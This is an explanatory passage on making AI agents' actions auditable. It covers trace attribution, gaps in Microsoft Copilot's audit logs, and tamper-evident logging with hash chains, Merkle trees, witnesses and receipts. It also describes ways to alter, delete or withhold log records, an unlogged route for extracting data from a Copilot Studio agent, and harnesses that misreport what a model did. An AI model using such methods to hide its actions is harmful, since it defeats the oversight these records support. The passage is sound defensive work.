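The courier seems to have started changing the booking 0.4 seconds before the shop asked it to. The parent identifier shows that the request came first, so the two clocks must disagree. Let *θ* be the courier's clock minus the shop's. The request cannot have arrived before the shop sent it, so 1.9 − *θ* ≥ 2.3, and *θ* is at most −0.4. The reply cannot have reached the shop before the courier sent it, so 4.5 − *θ* ≤ 5.3, and *θ* is at least −0.8. The courier's clock was therefore between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds behind the shop's. If the request and the reply took equally long to travel, it was 0.6 seconds behind, and the courier worked on the booking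 from 2.5 to 5.1 on the shop's clock.

An error this small can reverse the conclusion about whether a policy was followed. Suppose a member of staff had to approve the change first, and did so at 2.1 on the shop's clock. The raw times put the courier's work at 1.9, before the approval. The corrected times show the request reaching the courier between 2.3 and 2.7, after the approval. The shop should keep the original times alongside any correction, because clocks drift and an offset measured at ten o'clock may be wrong by noon.

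Engineers designed tracing to find faults, and many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces. Audit records should therefore include the trace identifier but still make sense without the trace. Wherever one record points to another, the second may be missing. For example, Microsoft's audit log for Copilot Studio agents holds an identifier for each conversation but not its text. A separate product tries to retrieve the text, but fails if the customer's retention policy has removed it.

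### Delegation and organisational boundaries

A trace continues only if every component passes on the identifiers. When one agent delegates to another, it often sends a message in ordinary language, and the second agent's harness may start a new run with a new trace identifier. The log may then show only the second agent's action, as with the deleted file earlier. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the log also omits the second agent's choice of a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions and code) during the run.

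The harness should attach the identifiers to the delegated task, because a model that has to copy a 32-character identifier into a message may drop it or get a character wrong.

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of the chain can be recovered from the log. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log contains the full chain, from the component that acted back to the person who started the work. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered. If three actions each have a chain of four links, and the log contains all four links for one action but only the first link for each of the others, completeness is one third and the average depth is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. The count stops at the first gap, so knowing which person was at the far end doesn't increase it if the agent in between is missing.

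Records are harder to join across organisations. The Trace Context standard lets a service at the edge of a secure network discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace, because outsiders could send any identifier they liked. The courier is also unlikely to give the shop its internal spans. Each company should therefore store the other's reference number with its own record, so that they can match the two in a dispute. A reference number helps people find a record but doesn't prove that the record is genuine, which is what a signed receipt is for.

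Some handovers don't involve a call. When people paste an agent's output into a ticket or report, the identifiers aren't copied with it. Agents that serve several users may also share stored material, and Nian and colleagues cite research in which material from one user's work affected another user's task without any attacker. A trace of the second task might show that the agent read from shared storage but not whose work the material came from.

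Nian and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could work out which agent wrote what after the normal logs were gone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key for each agent to slightly alter the probabilities with which that agent's model picks words, leaving a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the final document, scores each stretch against every key and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

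In experiments with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, and the stretches of text it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. On a separate measure, with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed text to the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, which is too low to justify blaming anyone, although the methods it was compared with reached only 0 to 4%.

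The operator also has to set up the keys in advance and control how the models generate text, which a customer of a hosted model often can't do. The method can suggest who wrote a paragraph, but it can't show who made a payment or whether a policy allowed it. The researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove the pattern. They acknowledge that the results for the gateway, the scanner and the recovery method all rely on tools they developed themselves, and that independent replication would strengthen the results.

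### People, agents and credentials

Even an unbroken trace may not show who was responsible if several people or agents appear under one name. The record needs to identify separately the person who asked for the work, the agent that did it and the credential the agent used. A credential is the password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. In the delivery case, these might be staff member 12, run 881 of the delivery agent and token 55.

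Companies often let agents share credentials for convenience. If the agent borrows an employee's token, the courier's log will contain the employee's name whether the employee or the agent changed the booking. If 30 agents share one service account, the courier's log can't show which of them acted, just as the record of the reboot "by root" couldn't show who was responsible. The shop's own harness logs may identify the agent, but the reviewer then has to trust the operator for something the courier's log should have confirmed independently. Sharing an account also makes it harder to respond to a problem, because the shop can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other 29.

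Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent a unique identity, a named owner, an approval record and a list of its credentials. The list needs dates, because a token may later pass to a different agent. A token can also carry some of this information. The token exchange standard for OAuth, a widely used system for granting access, lets a token identify the person as its subject and the agent as the "actor", with earlier actors nested inside. This works only if the receiving service reads and logs those fields.

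### File accesses missing from Microsoft's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents, is designed to have its actions logged separately from the user's. When it reads a file for an employee, the audit log gets a "CopilotInteraction" entry, which is separate from the entry for an employee opening the file directly. According to Microsoft's documentation, the CopilotInteraction entry identifies the user and the time, and its AccessedResources field lists every file or email that Copilot accessed to produce its answer.

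On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that this field was unreliable. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he was testing a product that used the log when he noticed that some file accesses were missing. He could reproduce the fault by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. This worked on any file the user had permission to open.

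Sources differ on what remained in the log. Korman calls the log empty, while heise online's *AI assistant*, a press account, refers to an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more specifically that the audit event existed but did not include the file's name. If so, the number of events would have looked normal, and the incomplete entry would have looked like an ordinary question that needed no file. Somebody investigating a leaked document would have found nothing by searching for its name.

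By Korman's account, Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that it had no plans to notify customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or referencing it, and the audit record listed the files. That single test supports the claim that Microsoft fixed the fault, but the fix doesn't restore the file names missing from older entries.

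Copilot's behaviour suggests that it compiled the list from the references in its answer instead of from the files it had opened. If so, users could change an audit record by how they worded a request, without access to the log. If the document store had recorded each file as it was read, that record would not have depended on how Copilot presented its answer. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*, a notice about an update in March 2024, acknowledges that the field had previously been empty whenever people asked Copilot about a meeting.

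Administrative actions can also be missing from logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that changing an agent's authentication, changing its conversation log settings, sharing it and publishing it had left no entries after 24 hours, although Microsoft's documentation listed all four actions as logged. Somebody with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off the conversation log and published the new version without those changes being logged, then extracted the agent's data from outside. The anonymous conversations would have left no CopilotInteraction entry either, because that record requires a signed-in user.

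Microsoft reproduced the fault, and by October 2025 Datadog had confirmed that all four kinds of entry were appearing. In November, Datadog found two of them missing again, so a customer who had run the same test only in October would have found nothing wrong. Datadog continued to find the two unreliable, but Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem. The evidence for this second failure comes only from Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

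## Detecting altered and missing records

Software faults left the gaps in Microsoft's audit logs, but somebody with something to hide could create similar gaps on purpose. In the refund case, a member of staff who typed 2,400 dollars instead of 240 would have a motive to tamper with the log. The shop might have one too if the customer sued. There are six things they could do:

- Change a record, so that the agent seems to have asked for 2,400 dollars.
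- Delete the record of the approval.
- Reorder the records, so that an approval given after the payment seems to come before it.
- Never write a record, for example by making the payment through a route that has no logging.
- Write a false record, such as an approval that nobody gave.
- Show different logs to different readers, such as one to the accountant and another to the customer's lawyer.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, deleted or reordered its records since the system wrote them. It is complete if every relevant event has a record, and true if each record matches what happened. A log can have integrity and still be incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that financial auditors already test separately whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded.

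### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record depends on that record and on the hash before it. If r(i) is the i-th record and H is the hash function, then

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), r(i))

The first record has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. Haber and Stornetta described this kind of chain in 1991 for timestamping documents. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey credit them for the chain central to their own log design. Sharif's format for agent logs also uses a chain.

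Here are three records from the refund, with invented hashes of four characters in place of the usual 64:

| i | Record r(i) | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05, database returns the order: 10 chairs at 240 dollars | a41f |
| 2 | 09:14:09, agent requests a refund of 240 dollars | 7c02 |
| 3 | 09:16:31, staff member 12 approves a refund of 2,400 dollars | e95b |

Suppose staff member 12 changes the amount in record 2 to 2,400 dollars. A reviewer who recomputes the chain still gets a41f for record 1, but gets 31d8 for record 2 instead of the stored 7c02. If staff member 12 also replaces 7c02 with 31d8, the mismatch moves to record 3, because H(31d8, r(3)) is not e95b. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 also breaks the chain, because record 3 is then hashed with a41f instead of 7c02.

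Hashes are quick to compute, so anyone who can write to the whole file can reseal the chain by recomputing every hash after the edit. The resealed log is internally consistent, so the edit can be detected only by comparing the log's last hash with a saved copy of the original, e95b. The chain therefore reduces the problem of protecting a whole log to protecting one short value.

### Keys and signatures

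Mixing a secret key into each hash stops anyone without the key from altering a record and recomputing valid hashes for the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a keyed chain on logs of ten records, with five kinds of tampering and 100 attempts at each. The check caught all 500 attempts. In the most elaborate attack, the attacker forged the first record's hash and copied the forged value into the second record. But the attacker never had the key, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked as designed.

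The machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find it. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme therefore replaces the key after every record. The logging machine starts with a key A(0) and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing record j, it computes the next key, A(j + 1) = H(A(j)), and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after record 500 finds only A(501). Nobody can reverse the hash, so the intruder can't recover A(500) or forge the earlier records. The trusted machine can compute every key from A(0) and check all the records.

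The intruder can still delete old records but can't forge replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing protects records written after the takeover, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. They also say that if the logging machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, it should send each record there immediately. Most companies running agents on servers have such a connection, so the scheme is more useful for devices that are often offline. It also doesn't protect against an operator who kept a copy of A(0).

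Checking a keyed hash requires the secret key, and anyone who has that key can also forge records, a problem that digital signatures avoid. The last hash in a chain depends on every earlier record, so one signature on it covers the whole log up to that point. The signature protects the log from outsiders, but an operator who holds the private key can alter records, recompute the hashes and sign the log again.

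### Merkle trees

A plain hash chain is slow to check. To show that one old record belongs to a log with a known last hash, the operator has to supply data for every later record.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d,

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

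An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. To prove that the third record is there, the operator supplies the record, d and H(a, b). The reviewer hashes the record to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the final value with the root. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

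A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the reviewer last saw it. Suppose the reviewer kept the root of the four-record log, R4, and the log now has eight records. The operator supplies x, the root of the four new records, and the reviewer checks that H(R4, x) equals the new root, R8. If somebody has changed one of the first four records, the operator can't find an x that works. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old length is not a power of two.

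*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a tree with a hash chain for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was present took about 3 KB of data with the tree, but might take 800 MB with a hash chain. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

Their tree can also show that a search left nothing out. If each branch records the largest refund below it, and the hashes cover those values, a reviewer who asks for every refund above 1,000 dollars can verify that the operator was justified in skipping a branch whose largest refund is 600 dollars. The proof covers only refunds in the log.

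These methods detect nothing unless somebody runs the checks. Crosby and Wallach write that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing" and warn that an operator who knows nobody will check a root is free to alter the records beneath it.

### Witnesses and write-once storage

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for agents, gives the example of an operator who deletes the records of an embarrassing Tuesday. Suppose the furniture shop's log contains 1,200 records at the end of Monday, 1,950 on Tuesday and 2,600 on Wednesday. On Thursday morning the shop deletes Tuesday's 750 records, renumbers the remaining 1,850 and recomputes the hash chain. Every hash in the new file is correct, and if the shop signs the file again, every signature is too.

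A witness is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the shop has sent these to a witness every evening, the witness holds "1,950 records, hash 5d3e" for Tuesday. The reviewer asks the shop for its first 1,950 records and recomputes the chain. On Thursday morning the shop has only 1,850, so it can't supply them. Once the log has grown past 1,950 records, record 1,950 will date from Thursday or later, and its hash won't be 5d3e. The shop can't solve this by filling the gap with 750 harmless records, because it can't construct a set that produces 5d3e.

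The witness never receives the records, so it can't restore them or identify what the shop removed. But its earlier entries can narrow the search. If Monday's hash still matches, the first 1,200 records are intact and the change is somewhere in the later ones.

How often the shop reports to the witness also matters. If it reports only in the evening, it can delete a morning record at lunchtime and leave no sign of it. More frequent reports shorten the time in which this is possible, and reviewers should investigate any missing report.

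A witness that the shop runs itself would prove nothing to a customer. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, makes this point, and he has a commercial interest in it because he plans to fund Halo-record by selling a hosted witness service. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a separate authorisation system for agents, also states that only comparison with a hash stored elsewhere can catch somebody with enough privileges to rewrite that system's entire log.

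Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey say that prevention requires write-once hardware, such as a writable CD-ROM or a paper printout, and they mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer to do this. A present-day equivalent is an object-locked bucket, a cloud storage area whose settings stop anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Unlike a witness, the bucket preserves the records themselves, but it also preserves any false ones, and it can conflict with a duty to erase personal data.

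An operator can keep two different logs and show them to different readers. Each log can be consistent on its own, so the readers have to compare what they received to detect the difference. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a signed root should pass it on to auditors, who then demand consistency proofs between the roots. Alternatively, the operator can publish each root where everyone will see the same value, such as in a newspaper. Schneier and Kelsey propose that separate machines record each other's latest hashes, so that anyone who rewrites one log must also rewrite the others.

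### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these methods protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to the bank's domain. If an authority makes a mistake or an intruder takes control of it, an impostor may get a certificate for that domain. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, puts certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees, so the bank can search for certificates it never requested. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

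Certificate Transparency logs are useful partly because browsers such as Chrome reject public certificates that come without signed evidence of logging, so an impostor gains little from an unlogged certificate. The rule is needed because a Merkle tree can't force anyone to submit a certificate. Most tools that AI agents use will carry out a request whether or not anyone has logged it, but a payment service could refuse any refund request that arrives without proof of logging.

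The logs also record only that an authority issued a certificate, not whether it was right to do so, so the domain's owner has to notice a wrong one. An agent's log likewise needs somebody who can notice errors, such as a customer who knows how many chairs went back.

### Missing and false records

Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses can't show that a party's own log is complete. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The log, its signatures and the hashes held by the witness are identical in both histories, so a reviewer who has only these can't tell whether every email had approval. The reviewer can distinguish the two histories only with a record that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

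Such a claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email without approval disproves it, if the list of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the reviewer needs evidence about every email the agent could have sent.

Zhao constructs an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The mismatch reveals a problem but not its cause. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on the fourth email remains undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

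Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a separate recorder that watches each route an agent can use, such as tool calls or messages to other agents, and numbers every event on it. If the record contains events 40 and 42 but not 41, the reviewer knows that an event is missing. This helps only when the event passed through a watched route and received a number. The disk-space agent's direct upload, for example, would leave no gap in the sequence.

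*Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions. It claims that an auditor can verify, without trusting the operator, that the system's log is complete and unaltered. The claim holds for records that an outside timestamp already covers, because the operator can't remove them unnoticed, but it doesn't hold for calls that never went through the system.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects misleading records written by the harness itself. They added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and modified the harness to leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and, in another 14, to insert a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because the harness computed the hashes from the misleading records.

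They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, which they ran unmodified, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs that used one vendor's model, either for this reason or because the harness rejected an argument. The records that remained looked complete and orderly.

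None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log designed so that entries could only be added, but the framework itself wrote that log. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that kept an independently checkable record.

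Dai and colleagues then kept a second log outside the harness, which captured the traffic between the harness and the model. They compared the two logs to find entries the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the outside log, and entries it had invented, which appeared only in its own. Using rules that were all fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 altered records, with no false alarms on 84 clean ones. The model provider's stored copies of the calls also matched the outside log exactly.

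Careful reading was much less effective. In an earlier set of runs, one model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers had made the alterations hard to spot, so clumsier ones might be easier to catch. The outside log was tested on small coding tasks, and an attacker who knew the log's rules might evade more of them.

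Two independent logs can contain the same error. If the document tool misreads the slip, the harness and an outside log will both correctly record "10 chairs" as its output, and the hashes computed from that output will be valid. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the entry with something closer to the event, such as the scan, the bank's record of the payment or the chair in the warehouse.

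### Two recorders for agents

*Right to History* argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their computers. Zhang built a program, PunkGo, to provide this record. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the action is within the agent's permissions and a resource budget. PunkGo adds a record of the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

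The median delay was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the kind of action, and the program handled about 400 actions per second. With 10,000 records, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. Producing that proof took about 19 milliseconds because the program loads every stored hash first, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 records as impractical. The program is fast enough for a personal agent that takes a few thousand actions a day.

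PunkGo's record is less complete than the stated right requires. The agent runs commands itself, then reports the results, and PunkGo checks the report's format but not its accuracy. PunkGo also does not record actions it rejects for lack of permission. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and only the 15 permitted actions appeared in the log. Zhang argues that the resource budget discourages agents from probing their limits and that an operator could switch on logging of refusals.

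Zhang also excludes attackers with administrator rights, who could rebuild the whole tree. On a personal computer, the owner usually has those rights, so although PunkGo can protect the owner's history from an agent, it can't prove to anyone else that the owner hasn't altered it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system designed for disputes between organisations. Each record covers an action from the agent's proposal, through the policy check and any approval, to the effect. It also identifies the information and code the agent used, and the agent that delegated the work. The recorder chains the records and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 records. It then combines each tree's root with the value from the previous batch and stores the result on a public blockchain.

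Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The paper describes this as the added overhead, but plain logging on the same machine took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. On five recordings of real coding runs, the protection added about 14 microseconds. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close the batch and sign a transaction. Zhang's higher figure includes permission checks and comes from a different machine, so it doesn't show that PunkGo's design is slower.

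The researchers also tampered with the log at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later event contained its hash. Adding the trees made these changes detectable too. The researchers detected a second, conflicting history only when they compared it with the values on the blockchain.

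The nine detections depended on the attacker leaving the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed those hashes would have escaped the chain's check at every position. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their system does not aim for completeness, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers copy and agree on, so no single party can easily rewrite old entries. When an agent's operator stores a hash there, it creates a dated record that the operator can't quietly replace, much like printing the hash in a newspaper.

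According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the particular advantage of storing these values on a public blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute need not have chosen a trusted witness beforehand. Anyone with the record and its proof can check them against the public value, even if the operator has gone out of business. Storing one value for every 100 events would cost about 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, so actual costs could differ considerably. Storing one value for every 1,000 events would reduce the cost on the cheaper network to 23 cents per 100,000 events, but at one event per second, up to almost 17 minutes of the latest records could be unprotected.

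The parties still need to agree in advance which blockchain account belongs to the shop, and the recorder's designers expect the operator to publish this separately. Without that agreement, the shop could store two histories under two accounts and later produce the more convenient one. The shop also keeps the records itself and can lose them or refuse to hand them over, in which case a reviewer can tell from the blockchain only that some record once existed.

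Other witnesses can often serve the same purpose as a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain but accepts that timestamping services and public logs may provide similar properties if people trust whoever runs them. Mandato uses a timestamping service and can use one qualified under the EU's eIDAS regulation, which gives its timestamps a legal presumption of integrity. Zhang rejected a blockchain because one person protecting a history from their own agents doesn't need agreement among organisations that distrust one another.

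Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that companies with an agreed auditor may find a public log or timestamping service cheaper and simpler. They did not test their system against these alternatives. A blockchain would add little for the furniture shop, which could agree on a witness with its payment provider in advance. It makes more sense for organisations that can't agree on any third party. In either case, a blockchain doesn't help with an unlogged payment or a misread slip.

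### Threats and mechanisms

In the table, "second record" means a log of the same activity that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

| Threat | Hash chain or Merkle tree alone | Signatures and replaced keys | Write-once storage | Outside witness | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a record | Detects it unless somebody reseals the log | Detect it if the attacker lacks the earlier keys | Prevents it once the record is stored | Detects it if the witness already holds a hash covering the record | Detects it if both logs cover the event |
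| Deleting a record | Same as for changes, but may miss the end of the log | Detect it when a trusted machine checks the whole log | Prevents it until the lock expires | Detects it through the record count and hash | Detects it if both logs cover the event |
| Reordering records | Detects it unless somebody reseals the log | Detect it if the attacker lacks the earlier keys | Prevents it once the records are stored | Detects it if the witness already holds a hash covering the records | Detects it if the second log preserves the order |
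| Never writing a record | No | No | No | No | Detects it if the action passed through the second log |
| Writing a false record | No | No, though a signature identifies the key used | No | No | Detects it if the second log has better evidence of the event |
| Showing different logs to different readers | No | Two conflicting signed roots prove it, if readers compare them | Only if all readers use the same stored copy | Detects it if all readers check the same witness | Can reveal which log departs from the second record |

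## Receipts held by another party

A second record is useful in a dispute only if whoever keeps it will produce it. The payment service has its own log of the furniture shop's refund, but it may have deleted the entry by the time anyone asks. If the shop blames the payment service for the error, the service also has a reason to edit its log. With a receipt, the service signs a statement about the refund when it handles the request, and the shop keeps the statement. The service can't delete or edit the shop's copy, and any change the shop makes would invalidate the signature.

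A signed receipt is strong evidence against the signer but weak evidence in the signer's favour. If the shop produces its own signed statement that it asked for 240 dollars, the payment service can reply that the shop could have signed it at any time. If the service produces a request for 2,400 dollars with the shop's signature on it, the shop will find that much harder to dispute.

### Four kinds of receipt

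In most products that offer receipts for agents, the agent's operator signs them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls what agents may do, requires a signed receipt for every action the software allows, refuses or holds for later. The receipt has nearly all the fields a reviewer of the refund would want, including the context at the time of the decision, and the reviewer can check its signature offline.

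The operator still decides what to sign. *CATP* (2026) describes a local authorisation system for agents in which each receipt copies the policy's fingerprint from the record made at the moment of the decision. A later edit to the policy file therefore can't change which policy the receipt identifies as in force. The paper acknowledges that a receipt can't independently prove that the host machine was trustworthy or that events happened in the order given. The receipt is still useful because it commits the operator to one account, which other evidence may contradict.

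The other kinds of receipt come from the service the agent called, the operator of a log, or a check on the computation itself.

| Receipt | Who signs | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did this" | The agent's operator | The operator's account of the action | Whether the account is true; actions the operator left out |
| "I was asked to do this" | The service that received the call | The request the service says it received, and its result | Whether the service is honest; calls to anyone else |
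| "This statement was registered" | The log operator | That a party made the statement and the log accepted it | Whether the statement is true; statements nobody submitted |
| "This model produced this output" | The model provider, or nobody if the evidence is a mathematical proof | That the output fits the named model and settings | Whether the output was right; what the agent did with it |

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

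Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which the service that receives an agent's call signs the receipt. It is meant for an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's machines. Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a vendor. The vendor keeps the agent's logs, so the shop needs evidence that the vendor can't edit. Sello provides it as follows:

1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. Whoever issues the agent's access token puts the public key inside the token and signs it.
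2. The agent presents the token with its refund request. The payment service checks the signature on the token and reads the shop's public key from it. A hijacked agent can't substitute another key, because that would invalidate the signature.
3. The service pays or refuses. It then writes a short record with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
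4. The service encrypts the record with the shop's public key, signs the encrypted version with its own key and submits it to a public log that outside witnesses check. The log returns a proof that it holds the entry.
5. When the shop wants to review the agent's activity, it computes a hash of the token and asks each log it trusts for the entries filed under that hash. It checks the log's proof and the service's signature on each entry, then decrypts the record.

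Someone who fully controls the vendor's machines could rewrite all of the vendor's logs but could not forge or alter the payment service's receipts. A stranger reading the public log could see which service signed an entry and under which token hash, but not what the entry contained. Someone who steals the service's signing key can put any date on a false receipt, so Sello rejects any receipt that the log accepted after the service revoked the key.

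The protocol assumes that attackers have neither the services' signing keys nor the shop's private key, and that at least one service the agent calls is honest. The shop also has to trust whoever issues the tokens. If the vendor issued them, it could insert its own public key and leave the shop unable to read the receipts. It could also make calls with a second token, and the shop wouldn't know to look for the receipts filed under that token.

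Even if every receipt is accurate, the shop may not receive all of them. If a log operator returns only 10 of 20 matching entries, those 10 will still pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, or having services submit each receipt to several logs. Rekor, the public log that the first version of Sello uses, doesn't index the field that holds the token hash, so step 5 may need extra software.

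Figuera built a working version and timed it on a laptop. A receipt is 467 bytes. Creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These times exclude sending receipts to a public log, because the test program used an internal stand-in for the log. The security analysis is an informal argument. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

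The paper claims that no other system combines signing by the receiver, encryption to the owner, a public log and lookup by the owner. That may well be right, but signing by the receiver is not new. The paper's comparison table marks a project called Signet as lacking it, although its text describes a version of Signet in which the called server signs its responses with its own key.

### Registering statements with a log

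The registration service in the architecture from the IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group issues receipts for statements that other parties have signed. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, specifies that a receipt contains the number of entries in the log, the statement's position among them, the hashes of an inclusion proof, and a signature on the root. It recommends leaving out the root itself, so that the person checking the receipt has to compute it from the statement. This prevents poorly written software from accepting a valid signature that belongs to another statement. The check doesn't require contact with the log.

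Suppose the shop's vendor signs and registers a statement that its agent asked for 240 dollars. The receipt proves that the vendor made the statement and shows when it was registered, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. The IETF document adds that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. It advises people not to accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt for it. This works well for a software package, which a buyer can decline to install, but does little for a refund that has already left the shop's account.

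The order of entries in the log doesn't prove the order of events, because a statement that appears earlier may have been signed later unless the log's published policy guarantees otherwise. A shop that needs to show that an approval came before a payment should include a hash of the signed approval in the payment request, since nobody can compute that hash until the approval exists.

The architecture and the receipt format are finished and are both proposed standards, but the parts specific to agents are unfinished. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists a document on how software should communicate with a log, which was with the RFC Editor in late November 2026, and a receipt format for another kind of log, which the IETF's steering group was due to consider on 17 December. It also lists 39 related drafts by individuals, none of which the working group has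 adopted. Fifteen of them mention agents in the title, including *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*. One of the fifteen, on attested agent payments, is now a two-page notice of discontinuation. A vendor that advertises SCITT receipts for agents may therefore follow a standard for registering records, but no agreed standard specifies what a record of an agent's action should contain.

### Signed mandates for payments

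Payment companies handle disputes every day, so they have a practical reason to want signatures from several parties. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that an agent makes for a person. Its central document is the mandate, a signed permission to buy particular goods or make a particular payment.

If an agent had bought the ten chairs under AP2, the shop would first have signed the checkout, which lists the goods and the price. The customer would then have approved two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each tied to that checkout by a hash. Customers give their approval on a screen controlled by ordinary code, because AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. A customer who won't be present can sign limits in advance, along with the agent's public key, and the agent then signs the final purchase. The shop and its payment processor each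 return a signed receipt, whether they accept or reject the mandate.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw and agreed to. AP2 lists who may be able to supply them, such as the shopping agent or the merchant for the checkout. It leaves retention and retrieval out of scope, so a customer could find that nobody kept the document that would have settled the dispute.

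AP2 defines mandates for purchases and payments but none for refunds. In the refund case, its mandates would prove that the customer bought ten chairs at 240 dollars each, but not how many the customer returned. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft on resolving disputes between agents, makes the more general point that a valid bundle of cryptographic proofs doesn't show that anyone fulfilled the contract. For example, a signed order for ten chairs doesn't show that all ten arrived.

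These formats may still change. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for login standards, announced in April that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 covering how a user's consent is defined and communicated, and Verifiable Intent covering how that consent is represented and verified as evidence.

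### Checking which model ran

The vendor may also want proof that its model provider served the model it paid for. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. The provider could sign a receipt naming the model, but Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the receipt would come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test the output.

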